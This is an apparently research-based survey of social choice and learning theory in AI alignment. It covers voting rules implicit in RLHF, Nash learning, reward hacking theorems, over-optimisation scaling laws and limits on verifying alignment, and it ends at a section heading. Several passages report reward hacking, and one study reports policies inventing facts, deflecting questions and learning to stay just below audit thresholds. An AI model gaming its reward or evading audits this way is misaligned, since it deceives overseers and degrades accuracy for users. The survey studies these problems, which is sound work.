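A model doesn't need a ranking if it can choose its answers at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* discusses Nash learning, which trains directly on preferences between pairs of responses instead of first reducing them to scores. It seeks a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time to those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can randomise. In the cycle with three equal groups, it gives each answer a third of the time. With Mishra's groups of 30%, 45% and 25%, it gives A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. If a rival policy always answered A, people would prefer the rival's answer 0.5 × 50% + 0.4 × 55% + 0.1 × 30% = 50% of the time, counting two identical answers as an even split.

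When an answer is chosen by random draw, two people who ask the same question may get different answers purely by chance, and a majority may still prefer some other answer to the one drawn. These drawbacks may be tolerable for a poem but not for advice about whether a medicine is safe.

Mishra proposes building separate models for groups of users with similar values, so that each of the three groups in the cycle could have its favourite answer. The developer would need to know which group a user belonged to and would have less data for each model. Some decisions, such as how self-driving cars should treat pedestrians, also need a common answer. Even for private matters, separate choices can conflict with unanimity. If Lewd and Prude each decide for themselves, Lewd reads the novel and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer it the other way round. That conflict seems worth accepting to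 let people run their own lives, and Sen himself used it to criticise the unanimity condition.

### Perfect learners, parliaments and markets

Arrow's theorem applies even to a learner with complete data and unlimited computation, so scaling can't remove the limit it sets. But it applies equally to a parliament, or to a market considered as a way of ranking the possible states of a society, so it gives no reason to expect AI to combine preferences worse than existing institutions do, or to get worse at it as models grow. It is also doubtful whether the cycle should count as a failure of alignment, because the users have no shared intention for the assistant to follow, and whichever answer it gives, two-thirds of them would prefer another.

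Greater capability could still help. Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, but a language model can write new ones. A better model might find an answer D that all three groups prefer to A, B and C, and a rule that respects unanimity would then rank D first. Better predictions of what individual users want would also make it more practical to give them separate answers.

Voters can replace a government, courts can protect minorities, and shoppers can buy different things, but a single model may lack comparable ways of handling disagreement. A company that trains one model for users in a hundred countries may settle their disagreements by a rule that none of them chose or knows about. Mishra suggests that developers state the rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's design and limits, and users have good reason to want this regardless of Arrow's theorem.

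## What a reward model learns when people disagree

A developer who trains one reward model on many people's comparisons of responses is applying a voting rule, usually without having chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule is the Borda count. They define a response's Borda count as its average win rate against the alternatives, which orders responses the same way as awarding points for each place in people's rankings. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

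Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but the reward model ranks B first. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual win rates. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted totals, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the totals in the last column. The scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

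More comparisons from the same people only make it more certain that the reward model will rank B first. A larger reward model doesn't help either, because this one can already assign any scores. Under the usual RLHF objective, if the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, the gap between B's and A's scores makes the trained model's odds of choosing B over A about 200 times the starting model's.

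Everyone ranks C just below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse draft of B. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. The winner also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. If the developer compared B with C less than an eighth as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first.

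B may be better on average if the 45% of raters who rank A last strongly dislike it, since B is everyone's first or second choice. But the Borda count reflects only how many alternatives each rater places below a response, not how strong the rater's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and may badly hurt the students who need it. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also prevent a small group with extreme views from dominating.

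### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks that response higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can lose even this property if its score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This can happen with Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of similar methods.

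Suppose responses have two features, x and y. Most raters value both equally, while the rest want as little x as possible and don't care about y. Three responses have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in reverse, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equally spaced. Only a reward that ignores y can space them equally. Both groups slightly prefer a response with features (−0.01, 0.02) to the one at (0, 0), but the reward model ranks it lower because it has less x. The full proof adds near-copies of all three responses to the data, so that the extra comparisons barely change the best fit.

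In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treated principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters and asked whether a more flexible reward model would solve the problem. Unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width above one, but their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. A model flexible enough to give every response in a fixed set its own score would respect unanimity within that set. Greater size can therefore help with this failure, but it can't stop the Borda count from overruling a majority.

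Better data can help too. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards agree with any unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Even then, the rewards may contradict the majority.

### One rater for each comparison

RLHF can overrule majorities, yet it works well in practice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is partly because of how developers collect data. Usually only one person labels each comparison, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. A response that beats all its rivals then has the highest possible total of win rates, and the reward model must rank it first. If the recorded choices form a consistent ranking, the reward model returns that ranking.

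The guarantee from Xiao and colleagues doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues, because it concerns agreement with the recorded labels rather than with most raters, and a single label may not reflect what most people want. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a different random rater labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons about 30% of the time, and B wins both of its own about 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% or so, the labels form a cycle and the three answers tie. The reward model follows the labels, but it puts A, the majority's favourite, first in fewer than a third of cases.

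The guarantee also weakens when a reward model generalises. If the model treats a thousand similar prompts alike, their single labels average out to roughly 55% and 45%, and it ranks responses by Borda count again.

Xiao and colleagues call the benefit of single labels "largely incidental". They recommend training only on the majority's choice when several people label each pair. This implements the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, so A would come first. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% majority. Ge and colleagues also prove that, with weighted-sum rewards, any rule that uses only majority choices can violate unanimity. They designed a version of the Copeland rule that imposes unanimity separately and satisfies both requirements.

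### How common cycles are

No scoring method can represent a majority cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that with three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each response has a weight, which is the same for every rater and stays within fixed limits. Each rater independently picks a first choice with probability proportional to these weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on.

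A cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If three raters rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups has a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

Adding raters can also remove the cycles. Under these assumptions, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the responses have different weights and enough people rank a fixed set of them, the majority will prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, which rules out cycles. With unequal weights, the theorem's cycles therefore come from having few raters and many responses, and don't require lasting disagreement between groups.

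A cycle among poor answers also matters little if most people prefer some other answer to each of them. But Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. The limits on the weights matter here because they stop one answer from being vastly better than all the others. That assumption fits requests for a poem better than arithmetic questions with one right answer.

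A reward model may miss these cycles if it can't tell the responses apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess prediction loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preferences that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In the earlier cycle with three equal groups, a model that can distinguish the answers has the same excess loss as one that can't, 0.082 bits per comparison, but all of it comes from the second part instead of the first.

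In tests that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. This is only weak evidence that richer representations are harmful in themselves. A reward model can ignore extra detail, so with perfect fitting and no other restrictions, more detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The minimum at intermediate detail probably reflects how they fitted or restricted the rewards. Their more important result for scaling is a lower bound on the loss that depends on cycles in people's preferences and that no choice of representation can remove.

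### How much welfare the voting rule can lose

Overruling a majority isn't always harmful, so *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value people lose. Each person values each response at a number between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the possible value.

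Their model describes each person's choices with a separate Bradley–Terry formula, in which β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone chooses a response they value at 1 over a response they value at 0 about 99% of the time.

Suppose a fifth of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A's average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for any other response. But at β = 5, people choose A over each alternative almost exactly half the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. With slightly different numbers, every pair splits exactly evenly, and no method can identify A as the best response on average from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

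In general, if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. Its policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, including the policy with the highest average value, and this limits how much worse than that policy it can be. For RLHF with no limit on drift from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the same expression. For large β, the distortion is at least about β.

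| β | Nash learning: worst-case distortion | RLHF with no limit on drift: upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β = 10 and almost all comparisons involve an excellent response C that the starting model hardly ever produces. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values only B, at 1. A and B both almost always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because those few users prefer it. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. If the limit on drift keeps the model from learning to produce C, training moves it towards B, whose average value is 1/500 of A's. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares policies only with others that the limit allows. If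 developers choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed β.

These worst cases aren't estimates of what users of existing chatbots lose. The example with C also requires the compared responses to be very different from those the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of responses match.

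### Finding groups in anonymous comparisons

Developers can avoid some of this loss if they can discover which people share preferences. Anonymous comparisons of pairs may not reveal this. In one hypothetical town, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B. Every pair splits evenly in both towns, so the comparisons look identical. But everyone's second choice is B in the first town and C in the second, so a good compromise in one town may be a poor one in the other.

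If each person ranks all three answers, the developer can tell the towns apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports more generally that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Even rankings of three can't separate every possible mixture of groups. The limit on pairwise comparisons applies when nobody records who made each one. Two linked comparisons from each person would also be enough to tell the towns apart, because in the first town everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second nobody holds both preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, a broad class of estimators can't reliably learn how much people's preferences vary.

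An even split doesn't have to mean that there are groups with opposing preferences. Everyone might be indifferent and choose at random because they have to answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies two ways to tell lasting disagreement from forced choice: repeating questions and letting people abstain. When a question is repeated, someone with a firm preference should give the same answer both times, while someone choosing at random between two options would do so only half the time.

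### Remedies and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Raters had judged some of the training comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the researchers did not include the criterion in the model's input. They then measured how often the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions in the table score each response near the bottom of its predicted range.

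| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range from a mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range over fixed categories, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The better cautious version nearly halved the preference for harmful answers, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The predicted ranges also showed that something was missing from the data. In the mean-and-spread version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

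These tests covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution also gives opponents of an answer extra influence, which is useful when someone asks how to build a bomb but less so for political questions, where almost any answer has strong opponents. The method also can't recover information missing from the comparisons, so it would learn the same ranges in both imaginary towns.

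Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for anonymous single comparisons, but it doesn't always protect minorities. Liu and colleagues prove that, with no limit on drift and no ties, if one answer beats every other by majority vote, Nash learning always gives that answer. With the original 55% and 45% groups, it would always answer A, the last choice of the 45%. It would also leave out the Pell Grant if most users preferred every alternative to it. Nash learning also needs a model of how each response fares against every other. For a hundred responses, that means 4,950 pairs instead of 100 scores, although a neural network can generalise between pairs.

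A personalised reward model takes information about the user as input, so one model could replace Mishra's separate models for different groups. It would let the college chatbot mention grants to the students who need them. But placing users in the right group takes data. If a user's choices reflect their group three times out of four, the developer needs nine choices from each user to place 95% of users correctly in one of two equally common groups. New users may not have made that many, and some users won't want a company to store a profile of their income or politics.

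## Lower bounds on learning a goal from limited or biased feedback

However a developer combines people's preferences, the resulting reward model is only a measurable proxy for what people want. Several theorems describe when a higher proxy score can lead to a worse outcome, and how much feedback a learner needs to avoid this.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if a change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no change can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

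Now suppose the robot can randomize its actions. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, it earns an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1.5. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every proxy. If the robot can use any randomised policy, a proxy and a true reward function are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

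J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these visit counts, the one in which reward rises fastest. If two reward functions point in different directions, some third direction leads uphill on one and downhill on the other. Randomised policies can shift the visit counts slightly in any feasible direction, so some change of policy follows that third direction.

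Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy doesn't help, because small shifts among them are still possible. For any finite list of policies, however, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward function.

The theorem doesn't show how much harm a bad change does. Suppose the proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 0. It is still hackable, but no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the owner's reward by more than 0.01. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts improvements that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot could earn a lower proxy reward by solving climate change instead. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, but it isn't a reason to worry about the proxy.

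### Leaving something out

The cleaning robot has time for every room, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy gives it no reason to make the kitchen worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the things people value compete for limited resources and the proxy leaves out at least one of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement and lowers the other two, the total climbs to 20, when all four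 equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

The loss is modest here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. In the general theorem, it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded set, so that pushing any attribute far enough becomes either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this holds if the value added by increasing each attribute, per unit of resources used, falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, maximising any fixed proxy that leaves out that attribute eventually brings total value below the chosen level.

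The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. If an extra unit of revenue were always worth twice the well-being it displaced, maximising revenue would remain beneficial indefinitely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it includes every attribute people care about.

More computation makes this failure worse if it is used only for optimisation, because the system passes the peak sooner. Using it to improve the proxy helps.

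### How much feedback settles a doubtful case

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how much feedback a learner needs when people's judgements are unreliable in some situations. Situations arrive at random, and a share α of them are hard. In these, people's choices between two actions differ from an even split by only a small margin ε. Comparisons in the other situations reveal nothing. There are two possible worlds, with opposite right answers in the hard situations, and acting as if in the wrong world costs γ on average. After n situations, every learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

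(γ/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε artanh(2ε), or about 8ε².

The proof quantifies the earlier argument about two worlds with the same data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each comparison in a hard situation adds κ to the divergence between the data from the two worlds. On average, at most nα of the situations are hard, so the divergence is at most nακ. By a standard inequality, any method of guessing the world then errs with an average probability of at least ¼exp(−nακ), and each error results in a loss of γ.

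Gaikwad pairs this with an upper bound for a learner that has a "calibration oracle", which flags the hard situations. The learner asks for one comparison in each flagged situation and follows the majority. To reduce the expected loss to η, it needs at most about

(1/(2αε²)) × ln(γ/η)

situations. If 1% of situations are hard and the margin is 5 percentage points, then α = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and 1/(αε²) = 40,000. This figure comes from the upper bound, which halves it and multiplies it by the logarithm. Reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at most about 92,000 situations by this method. The lower bound implies that no method can do it with fewer than about 16,000.

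Only about 920 of the 92,000 situations are hard. The oracle lets people skip the other 91,000 or so comparisons, which would be useless, but hard situations don't arrive any sooner. Gaikwad calls n a number of queries, but in the proof of the lower bound it is the number of situations. A learner that knew where to ask could need about a hundredth as many comparisons as the formula suggests.

A more important problem is that Gaikwad's proof concerns weak feedback, although the paper presents the result as a limit on biased feedback. The proof assumes that people choose action A 55% of the time in the world where A is right and 45% of the time in the world where B is right. The more common choice is correct in both worlds, so the loss shrinks exponentially with more data, contrary to the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

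Under the paper's own description of the feedback, people favour the right action 55% of the time in one world and only 45% of the time in the other. They then choose A 55% of the time in both worlds, so the data are identical and the learner loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many comparisons it sees. This is worse than weak feedback, which only increases the number of comparisons needed. An oracle that flags the hard situations wouldn't help unless it also revealed which way people's judgements leaned.

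### Agreeing on many objectives

A learner may also have to learn many goals at once. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among people and AI systems that start with different beliefs and private information. For each of M objectives, such as honesty or privacy, they exchange messages until their estimates of how well the objective is met are very likely to be within ε of one another. They are assumed to be perfectly rational and to have unlimited computing power, so the only difficulty is how much they must communicate.

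In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi proves that in the worst case N participants must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Ten times as many objectives cost ten times as much, and twice as many participants cost four times as much. Greater precision is cheap by comparison: reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the cost.

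Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" and advises developers to agree on a small set of objectives. The general bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it supports this conclusion only if that number is enormous, as it would be if every possible state of the world needed its own objective. Ignoring an unknown constant, the formula gives about 40,000 bits for one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and a precision of 0.001. That is 5 kilobytes, less than the text of a short essay.

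A stronger bound covers a narrower class of conversations, in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the participants first establish a common starting point in a particular way. It adds a term proportional to Dν, where D is the number of possible states in a task and ν is the distance between the participants' initial beliefs. A task with 30 independent yes-or-no features has about a billion states. With ν = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, the same example would need about 54 gigabytes, more than any person could supply.

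Both bounds describe worst cases, in which agreeing on one objective doesn't help with the next. People's values overlap, and a few shared principles may settle thousands of cases. People may also have done much of the necessary communication already, through the writing that language models learn from, though they would still have to show a model which values to follow.

Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large space of states, because a limited sample will miss rare cases where mistakes are harmful. A random sample of 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing a dangerous kind that occurs once in a million. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on situations where failure would do the most harm.

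### Measuring over-optimisation

Most later work builds on an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge millions of responses would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised language models against each proxy. As the proxy score kept climbing, the gold score first rose and then fell.

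One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, the gold score followed

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the optimised model is no better than the original. The researchers fitted the formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

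Ordinary noise can't fully explain the fall in the gold score, so the proxies must also have had errors that optimisation could exploit. If a proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy instead of falling.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

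In this experiment, the gold model supplied perfectly consistent labels for training the proxies and also scored the results. The decline therefore reflects what the proxies failed to learn, and scale can reduce that gap. The experiment can't reveal errors that human raters make consistently, such as overlooking the value of option B in the earlier example, because a gold model trained on human choices would make the same errors.

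Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far more data can move the peak. They argue that optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many random draws, where the rewards diminish quickly. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only 4.9. For m comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

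√min(log m, K).

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well at every proxy size, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxies. In its simplest form, the formula predicts that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The gain has no ceiling, so this is not an irreducible failure, but collecting more comparisons reduces it slowly. The result also implies that the amount of optimisation, K, should grow with log m. For best-of-n sampling, twice as many comparisons justify choosing among about twice as many responses.

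The newest evidence on policy size is less reassuring than Gao and colleagues' result. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against language-model judges. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies did better throughout. When the judge reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured distance from the starting model rather than training steps. A larger policy may move the same distance in fewer steps.

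Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve for direct preference optimization and related methods. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so larger models may avoid some of the crudest errors.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward in three model families had no matching gain in quality. Neither of its two proxies measured factual accuracy. One rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in at least 97% of tests. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected between 67% and 98% of factual questions. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimizing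 the proxy reduced what it left out, in this case accuracy.

### Ways around the results

Each of the usual remedies drops an assumption behind these theorems or experiments.

| Remedy | Assumption it drops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Optimisation continues as far as it can | A reliable sign that quality has peaked |
| Stay close to the starting model | The policy can change without limit | An acceptable starting model |
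| Leave everything else unchanged | The system may sacrifice whatever the proxy omits | A way to detect side effects |
| Keep updating the proxy | The proxy is fixed | People who notice problems and can intervene in time |
| Seek feedback where it matters | Comparisons are spread at random | Knowledge of where judgements are weak or mistakes costly |

Early stopping works only if developers can find the peak, which the proxy score doesn't show. A schedule tuned on a smaller model may also be wrong for a larger one. In the experiment with the reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked about 190 steps earlier.

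In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty doesn't make the proxy unhackable, since the policy can still change slightly in every direction, but it limits the damage. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy within a KL divergence of K can be worse than the starting model by at most √(K/2), which is 0.1 at K = 0.02. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a divergence of about 5.9, where the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Much practical optimisation therefore depends on the proxy being good.

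A developer may also not need every improvement in the proxy to be an improvement in the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the optimised one and a trusted reference, and proves that under its conditions the repaired proxy and the true reward function don't rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this comparison because the theorem assumes a continuous range of policies.

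Updating the proxy can improve outcomes as well as prevent harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of optimisation does so if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world only slightly between updates. If the system also leaves attributes outside the proxy unchanged, a suitable choice of proxy at each round leads to the best possible state. These results assume that people know what matters most at each point and that the system lets them change its goal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, adapting the reward model during training to changes in the policy's internal activity.

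Targeted feedback can greatly reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, as Gaikwad's example shows, but policies may learn to evade it if the targeting is predictable. Wang and colleagues found that frequent audits curbed the unearned reward, but they also saw an early sign that policies were learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. Auditing some responses at random as well would make that strategy less rewarding.

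## Limits on proving that a system is aligned

An audit examines only some of a system's responses, while a mathematical proof could in principle cover all of them, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Several theorems limit what such proofs can establish, and some researchers conclude that nobody can ever show that an AI system is aligned.

### Why no checker works for every program

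No program can read the code of any other program and always decide correctly whether it would ever send money to a stranger. Suppose P is any program without access to payments, and a new program runs P and then, if P finishes, sends money to a stranger. The new program sends money exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker could also be used to determine whether any given program finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program would finish. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads another program's code, predicts whether that program would finish when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, D would finish exactly when it didn't finish, which is impossible.

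Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alignment is such a property, so even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of it, no checker could decide for every program whether it was aligned.

The theorem doesn't make any particular program's behaviour unknowable. For example, a program that only prints "hello" clearly never sends money. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

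The impossibility result also doesn't strictly apply to today's language models. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) acknowledges that a model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision isn't a fully general computer. It can receive only finitely many inputs, so a checker could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, the number of possible inputs has about 470,000 digits, which is too many to check in practice.

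### Why finite networks are hard to check

A checker can read the network's weights and reason about many inputs at once instead of trying them one by one. This can still be very hard, because a network can encode a difficult puzzle such as 3-SAT. Each clause in 3-SAT joins three conditions with "or", as in "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all the clauses.

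Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns any such puzzle into a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The clause above becomes

⅔ × [ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓).

If 1 means yes and 0 means no, this equals ⅓ when at least one variable is 1, and 0 when none is. The network adds the results for all the clauses, and Soltanalian proves that fractional inputs never give a higher total than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1. With 300 clauses, the output can reach 100 if some choice satisfies them all, but otherwise it never exceeds 99⅔. A checker that could always decide whether the output can exceed 99.9 would therefore solve the puzzle.

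3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already proved that one hidden layer is enough to make checking this hard. Soltanalian's main contribution is to show that the difficulty doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight doesn't remove it. But the result is still about the worst networks, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to check.

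Larger networks can take much more computation to check exactly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and its output within each region is a linear function that is easy to check. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study methods that go through these regions one at a time. A network with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units can have more than 10²³ regions, and doubling the number of units multiplies the possible number of regions by about 1,000.

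### Sound, complete and fast

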